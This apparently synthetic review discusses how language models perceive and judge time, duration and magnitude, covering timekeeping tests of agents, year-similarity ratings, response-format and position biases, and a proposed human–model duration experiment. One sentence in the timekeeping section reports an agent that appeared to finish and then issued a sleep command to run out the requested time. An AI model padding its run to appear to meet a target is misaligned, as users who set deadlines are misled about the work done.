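Newer systems can often check a clock. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 as agents, running each model in software that let it use tools and look up the time. In one test, the agents estimated how long a finished run had taken. Removing information about time from the record made the typical error five times as large for Sol, 2.5 times for Astra and 1.9 times for Fable. Most of the increase came from short questions on which the agent had worked or waited for a requested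 period. The text of such a run contains few clues to how long it took, so the accurate estimates had depended on clock readings.

In another test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable's errors resembled Vierordt's law. It worked for a median of 1.8 times the requested time on each task's shortest request and 0.3 times on the longest.

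These errors can arise without a prior or noisy timing. If a task takes an agent 10 minutes whatever the instructions, the agent takes twice as long as requested when the user asks for 5 minutes, and a quarter as long when the user asks for 40. Fable behaved rather like this. When the requested time for the same task became 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, compared with 5.0 times for Sol and 12.1 times for Astra. Fable's working time followed the request much more closely on open-ended tasks, where there was always something left to improve. The same pattern has a different cause in people reproducing the length of a tone, because that task has no natural end.

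Good timekeeping doesn't prove that a model has a sense of time either. In 14 of 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra appeared to finish its work and then issued a command to sleep. An agent with a clock is like a person wearing a watch, which experiments on human timing don't allow. Its results show whether it checks the time and acts on it, which matters a great deal to anyone who gives it a deadline. To test how well it judges duration unaided, researchers have to remove the clock, the timestamps and any other record of elapsed time.

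### How far apart dates seem

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the ratings with three kinds of distance. One was the difference between the logarithms of the years. Another was the edit distance between the two numerals. The third measured each year from a reference year R, which they set at 2025. For two years i and j on the same side of R, it is

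d(i, j) = | ln|R − i| − ln|R − j| |.

By this formula, the same gap in years counts for more when it is closer to the present. For a gap of nine years, the distance is 2.30 between 2015 and 2024, 0.09 between 1916 and 1925, and 0.02 between 1525 and 1534.

The distance from 2025 explained 54% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 45% for the plain logarithm and 40% for edit distance. Distance from 2025 was also the best fit for six of the 12 models, mostly larger ones. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a subjective present and that their perception of time follows the Weber–Fechner law (Weber's and Fechner's laws together).

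The evidence for the reference year is mixed. The researchers fixed it at 2025 in advance instead of estimating it from the ratings. When they looked separately for the years that each model distinguished most sharply, they got 2024 for GPT-4o but about 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year", the distance from 2025 still fitted GPT-4o's ratings slightly better than the plain logarithm did (65% against 63%), so for that model the pattern was not specific to dates. The plain logarithm is also a poor test of compression here, because the latest year is only 1.7 times the earliest and a logarithm is almost a straight line over such a narrow range.

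The pattern may come largely from the text that models learn from. Li and colleagues examined three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. Distance from 2025 accounted for 52–64% of the variation in how far apart these models placed the years. Text describes many distinct events in recent years but hardly any in 2430 or 2440, so a model could rate distant years as similar because it has little information to tell them apart.

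Logarithmic spacing of this kind is a finding about concepts, because the model doesn't have to measure any interval between the question and its answer. A similarity rating has no true value, so it can't have a bias in the psychophysical sense. Li and colleagues took a single rating per pair at a temperature of 0, which provides no measure of noise, so scalar variability can't be tested. They collected no ratings from people. Even if people's ratings had the same shape, they would be little evidence of how well anyone judges duration, because a historian who finds the 1530s and 1540s much alike can still judge the length of a 2-second tone as well as anyone else.

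## How much the task format changes the comparison

In one test in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had to say which of two numerals, such as 47 and 83, was larger, and was right 50% of the time. In another part of the study, with a different prompt, both Mistral and Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared numerals correctly at least 97% of the time. Anyone who saw only the first result might conclude that Mistral can't compare numbers.

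In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should separate what a system can do (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Developmental psychologists already do this with infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they do so because they have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats, which shows that they know something about gravity.

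*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human-like abilities into a model's answers too easily, and against dismissing an ability because the model doesn't show it in a human way. Task format affects people's judgements too, so a comparison is misleading mainly when the format helps or hinders one side more than the other.

### Different stimuli

In BayesBench's maze task, someone who looks at a picture of the path has to estimate the straight-line distance from its start to its end, but a reader of the text version can calculate it. For example, if the text describes a path that goes 3 steps right, 2 up, 1 right and 1 up, the path ends 4 steps to the right of its start and 3 steps above it, so the distance is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

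Most models in BayesBench did better with text than with images, except in the maze task, where the descriptions were long and detailed. GPT-5 Mini, however, had a nearly perfect score on the text mazes. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning, which they couldn't switch off. Its text score therefore probably reflects arithmetic rather than spatial judgement, so comparing it with the score of a person who saw the picture would be misleading.

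Researchers can remove the mismatch by giving people the text as well, but this may change how people behave. Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, had 302 people play a game in which they either chose a word to describe one of three objects or worked out which object a word referred to. Earlier versions used pictures, but this one described the objects in words so that people and models would process the same material. People chose plainly wrong options fairly often, whereas participants in an earlier experiment with pictures did so in at most 0.3% of trials. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a text version of a visual task needs its own human baseline.

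Text can also add a step unrelated to magnitude, such as converting units. Cacioli tested durations from one second to one year and distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres, all in everyday units. A model that compares "1 year" with "200 days" has to convert one into the other. Both models scored 47–50% on these questions, although their hidden states spaced durations and distances in a compressed way, much as they did numbers.

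The mixed units may explain these scores. In the models' hidden states, equal magnitudes in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than different magnitudes in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened, but did not, because the models were at chance on these questions anyway. This reasoning is weak, since the mixed units could be why they were at chance. Units may not be the whole explanation, because the same models did much better with expressions such as "three dozen", which also need converting. Until someone runs the test with a single unit, the result shows only that the models failed the mixed-unit version.

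### The position of the answer

The table shows how much the two models' accuracy varied across Cacioli's comparison tasks. Mistral scored 50% on plain numerals because it favoured one answer position. A model that always picks the same position is right half the time if the larger number appears equally often in each position.

| What the models compared | Llama, % correct | Mistral, % correct |
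|---|---|---|
| Plain numerals | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Quantities mentioned in a short context | 90.6 | 86.3 |
| Expressions such as "three dozen" | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| Approximate sums, such as 47% of 89 and 38% of 112 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| Durations in mixed units | 47.9 | 47.1 |

Llama scores 50 points higher than Mistral on numerals and 11 points lower on approximate sums, so a researcher could rank either model first by choosing the task. Mistral's near-perfect score with the other prompt suggests that the format used for numerals suited Llama but not Mistral. Cacioli argues that formatting didn't cause Mistral's failure, because Llama had the same template and answer labels, but the same format can affect two models differently. Results on the main task also suggest that format matters. The format planned before the study produced 50% accuracy and a position bias. Cacioli then labelled the options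 A and B and added each model's chat template, the markup placed around a user's message. The scores for expressions such as "three dozen" come from this version, which kept the same expressions and ratios.

A strong position bias doesn't mean that a model has no information about the stimuli. Let e be the strength of its evidence about which stimulus is larger and b its preference for answering "first". Measure both in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and suppose that they add. The log-odds of answering "first" are then L₁ = b + e when the larger stimulus comes first and L₂ = b − e when it comes second, so

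e = (L₁ − L₂) / 2 and b = (L₁ + L₂) / 2.

If e is 1 and b is 4, the model answers "first" with a probability of 99% in one order and 95% in the other. At a temperature of 0, it always answers "first" and scores 50%. Without the position bias, it would score 100% at a temperature of 0 and 73% at a temperature of 1. An experimenter can recover e by testing both orders and reading the probabilities, but can't separate the evidence from the bias by testing only one order.

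AI models can give contradictory answers with high confidence. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined models that had to choose the more relevant of two documents. When a model's choice changed with the order of the documents, its confidence was above 0.95 in both orders about 75% of the time. A high-confidence choice in one order therefore still needs to be checked in the other.

### Two options or four

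Bao and Srikumar gave people two options when asking which of two events felt longer. They tested 14 models with the same two options, and again with "same" and "cannot tell" added. The table shows how often five of the models chose the passage written to feel longer, averaged over both passage orders. It also gives the order gap, which is how many percentage points more often a model chose that passage when it came first than when it came second.

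| Model | Average, two options (%) | Average, four options (%) | Order gap, two options | Order gap, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 | 75 | 50 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65 | 65 | 39 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74 | 62 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76 | 73 | −5 | −2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 79 | −4 | −2 |

Averaging over the orders made the results fairly stable across formats. For 12 of the 14 models, the average differed by less than 5 points between the two formats, even where the order gap changed a lot. Testing only one order would have been badly misleading for the models with large gaps. With two options, Gemma 3 27B chose the predicted passage 96% of the time when it came first and 46% when it came second, suggesting a very strong illusion in the first order and none in the second.

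With the extra options, models also differed in ways that the two-option format could not show. Gemma models almost always picked one of the passages, while Qwen models declined to choose about 10% of the time, mostly by answering "cannot tell". The gpt-oss models answered "same" up to 85% of the time in some conditions. The question states that both events lasted equally long, so "same" would be correct if a model took the question to be about actual duration. Bao and Srikumar never offered people this option, so nobody knows how many would have chosen it. Part of the apparent agreement between people and models may therefore come from forcing both to pick a passage.

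### Ratings, choices and probabilities

A rating can miss a preference that a direct choice reveals. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested models that judge recordings of speech. One of them, SQ-LLM, gave the same average rating when recordings were made louder. But when it had to choose between two versions of a recording, it chose the louder one 59% of the time.

The likely reason is that models use few of the available ratings, much as people round their estimates of time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model scoring other models' responses used only about 20 different values and gave identical scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. When asked to choose directly between the responses in 7,000 matched pairs, the model almost always expressed a preference, and its decisions improved substantially. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees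 for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, judged the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its direct comparisons correlated with the true difficulty at 0.40, and its absolute ratings at only 0.18.

Ratings may contain as much information as choices. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared both methods against human scores. Choices first appeared better, but the advantage disappeared after recalibration. The ratings had ordered the papers about as well but placed the scores badly on the scale, which in psychophysical terms means they had more bias but no more noise. The number of possible answers also matters. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), comparisons with two possible answers did better overall than those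 with finer degrees of preference.

Researchers can also skip the written answer and read the model's probabilities. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested open models of different sizes both ways. They asked the models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and separately checked which sentence each model gave the higher probability. The models did worse when they had to answer the question. They also did worse on reasoning problems when they had to produce the answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of given answers. Both gaps were larger in smaller models and in models with less training. A larger model could therefore appear to judge magnitudes better than a smaller one only because it is better at answering questions in that format.

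The size of this effect depends on the task. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared methods for getting models to reproduce particular people's survey answers. In a 2025 German survey, replacing first-token probabilities with other methods changed agreement with those answers by up to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an American survey, the same methods changed it by only about 0.01. Researchers therefore have to measure the method's effect in their own task instead of applying a standard correction.

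Researchers who read a model's probabilities must still decide how to combine them. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 100 questions. Averaging the probabilities predicts that people will be right 60% of the time, while counting the most probable answers predicts 100%. In the word game, Franke and colleagues found that some ways of combining the probabilities matched people's overall choices and others didn't, and that the best way differed between models. All of them still gave poor predictions for individual questions, where GPT-3.5's probabilities varied in ways that people's choices did not.

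### Practice, feedback and memory

People usually get instructions and some practice before the first scored trial of an experiment, while a model may get neither. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a case where this difference changed the result. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as choosing "are" over "is" in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are old". The people had detailed instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

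The mismatch can also favour the model. Bao and Srikumar asked people to go with their first instinct and answer within about 15 seconds, while several of the models reasoned before answering. Another difference had little effect. When a reply did not name exactly one option, the researchers asked some models again, up to nine times, but they didn't do this with people. This affected 22% of Qwen3-8B's trials on the hand-edited pairs. Leaving out the repeated and unfinished trials of the two Qwen models changed the averages across all models by at most 2 percentage points.

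Memory is harder to match. A person in a timing experiment has a vague impression of the last few intervals, whereas the written record in a BayesBench prompt does not fade. Starting every trial with an empty context removes the record entirely, which does not resemble human memory either. When Ma and colleagues added a sentence giving the range of recent values, the evidence that models were updating their estimates from trial to trial dropped sharply. A difference between people and models in sequential effects may therefore reflect how the researcher wrote the prompt.

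### The risk of flattering the model

If researchers may adapt the format to the model, they can keep adapting it until the model does well. Suppose a model can't compare durations and guesses on 100 trials with each of ten prompts. Its scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the ten will average about 58%. The people in the experiment had only one set of instructions, so the comparison would unfairly favour the model. Testing the chosen prompt on new trials removes this advantage.

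Worked examples carry a similar risk, because they can teach a model something the test is supposed to measure. In the melody study, changing the speed of the examples shifted the range of speeds at which models recognised the tunes. Examples from the middle of a range can also produce a central tendency bias by suggesting what answers to expect.

Millière and Rathkopf would reply that a model can be competent without working as people do. A model that learns a general method of addition that no person uses can still add. On their view, reasoning before answering may also reveal an ability that a quick answer hides, as pen and paper does for a student who can't solve a problem mentally. This is a convincing reason to let GPT-5 Mini reason first if the question is whether it can work out the distance across a maze. But if the question is whether it estimates distance as people do, calculation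 replaces the process being studied, as a ruler would in a test of human vision.

To make the comparison fair, Firestone recommends giving people the machine's limitations as well as adapting the test to the model. For example, some image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and they confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone found that people given the same restriction agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance would predict, even though labelling noise this way seems nothing like human vision.

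A third option is to give people and machines different but equivalent stimuli. People recognise objects in small pieces of a photograph almost perfectly until the pieces shrink to a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Machines' accuracy declined only gradually when researchers selected the pieces using tests on people, but it showed the same sudden collapse when another team later selected pieces using tests on machines.

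Some differences remain after such adjustments. In Firestone's example, researchers trained nine neural networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. People find this trivial, but all nine networks stayed at or near chance, and none of the usual differences in format seemed to explain it. The researchers concluded that networks of this type, which pass information in one direction only, have a fundamental limitation. Funke, Borowski and colleagues later questioned that kind of conclusion in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021). Their experiments suggest that visual reasoning tasks might not require feedback connections. Particular networks can therefore fail a fair test without showing that all networks of their type would fail.

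### A design for comparing durations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model that accepts audio is less precise than people at comparing durations. The following design deals with most of the problems above.

Forty people and the model receive the same recordings, each with two tones separated by half a second of silence. One tone lasts 0.8 seconds, which is too short for counting to help much, and the other is 5%, 10% or 20% shorter or longer. The pitch changes from one recording to the next, so the model isn't just returning the same answer to the same file.

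Each of the six differences occurs both with the 0.8-second tone first and with it second. Each person completes 20 trials of each combination, for a total of 240 trials per response format.

In one session, people and the model say which tone was longer. In another, they estimate the length of each tone in milliseconds, and the researcher counts the tone with the larger estimate as their choice. Equal estimates count as half a choice for each tone. Both formats then produce the same kind of data, so the researcher doesn't need to convert one type of threshold into another.

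The people and the model get the same instructions and 12 practice pairs with the correct answers, one for each combination of difference and order. The model gets the practice pairs as in-context examples. It then works through each person's sequence of trials, with the earlier recordings and its own answers in the context. A second run tests how much this history matters by clearing everything before each trial except the practice pairs. The researcher reports the sampling temperature and, if the provider releases them, the answer probabilities.

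For each person and for the model, the researcher fits the curve

P("second tone longer") = Φ((d + b) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the second tone's duration minus the first's, as a percentage of 0.8 seconds. The value b measures any preference for the second tone, which people may have too, and σ measures noise. The Weber fraction at 75% correct is 0.674σ. If σ is 15%, the Weber fraction is about 10%, and 240 choices would place it between roughly 8% and 13%.

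The experiment also needs a control for the format. In 40 extra trials, people and the model say which of two tones is higher. The pitches are far apart, and the instructions about how to answer stay the same. In another 40 trials, one tone lasts twice as long as the other. A model that fails the pitch control may be unable to use the format, so its results can't show how well it judges duration. If a model passes the pitch control but fails on the doubled tones, the problem is more likely to be with duration.

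Before collecting any data, the researcher writes down what counts as a real difference. The whole 95% interval for the model's Weber fraction must lie outside the range that covers the middle 90% of individual listeners. It must lie on the same side of that range in both response formats, and again with new tones and new practice pairs. Suppose the listeners' range is 6–18% for choices and 8–24% for estimates. Four hypothetical models might then give these results.

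| Model | Pitch control, % correct | Weber fraction from choices | Weber fraction from estimates | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 30% | 36% | Less precise than people, if the repeat agrees |
| B | 97 | 31% | 13% | The format causes the apparent difference |
| C | 99 | 11% | 12% | No difference found |
| D | 52 | Not measurable | Not measurable | No conclusion about duration |

Model B would look much less precise than people if a study used only choices, but typical if it used only estimates. In practice, anyone who needs this model to compare two durations should ask it to estimate both.
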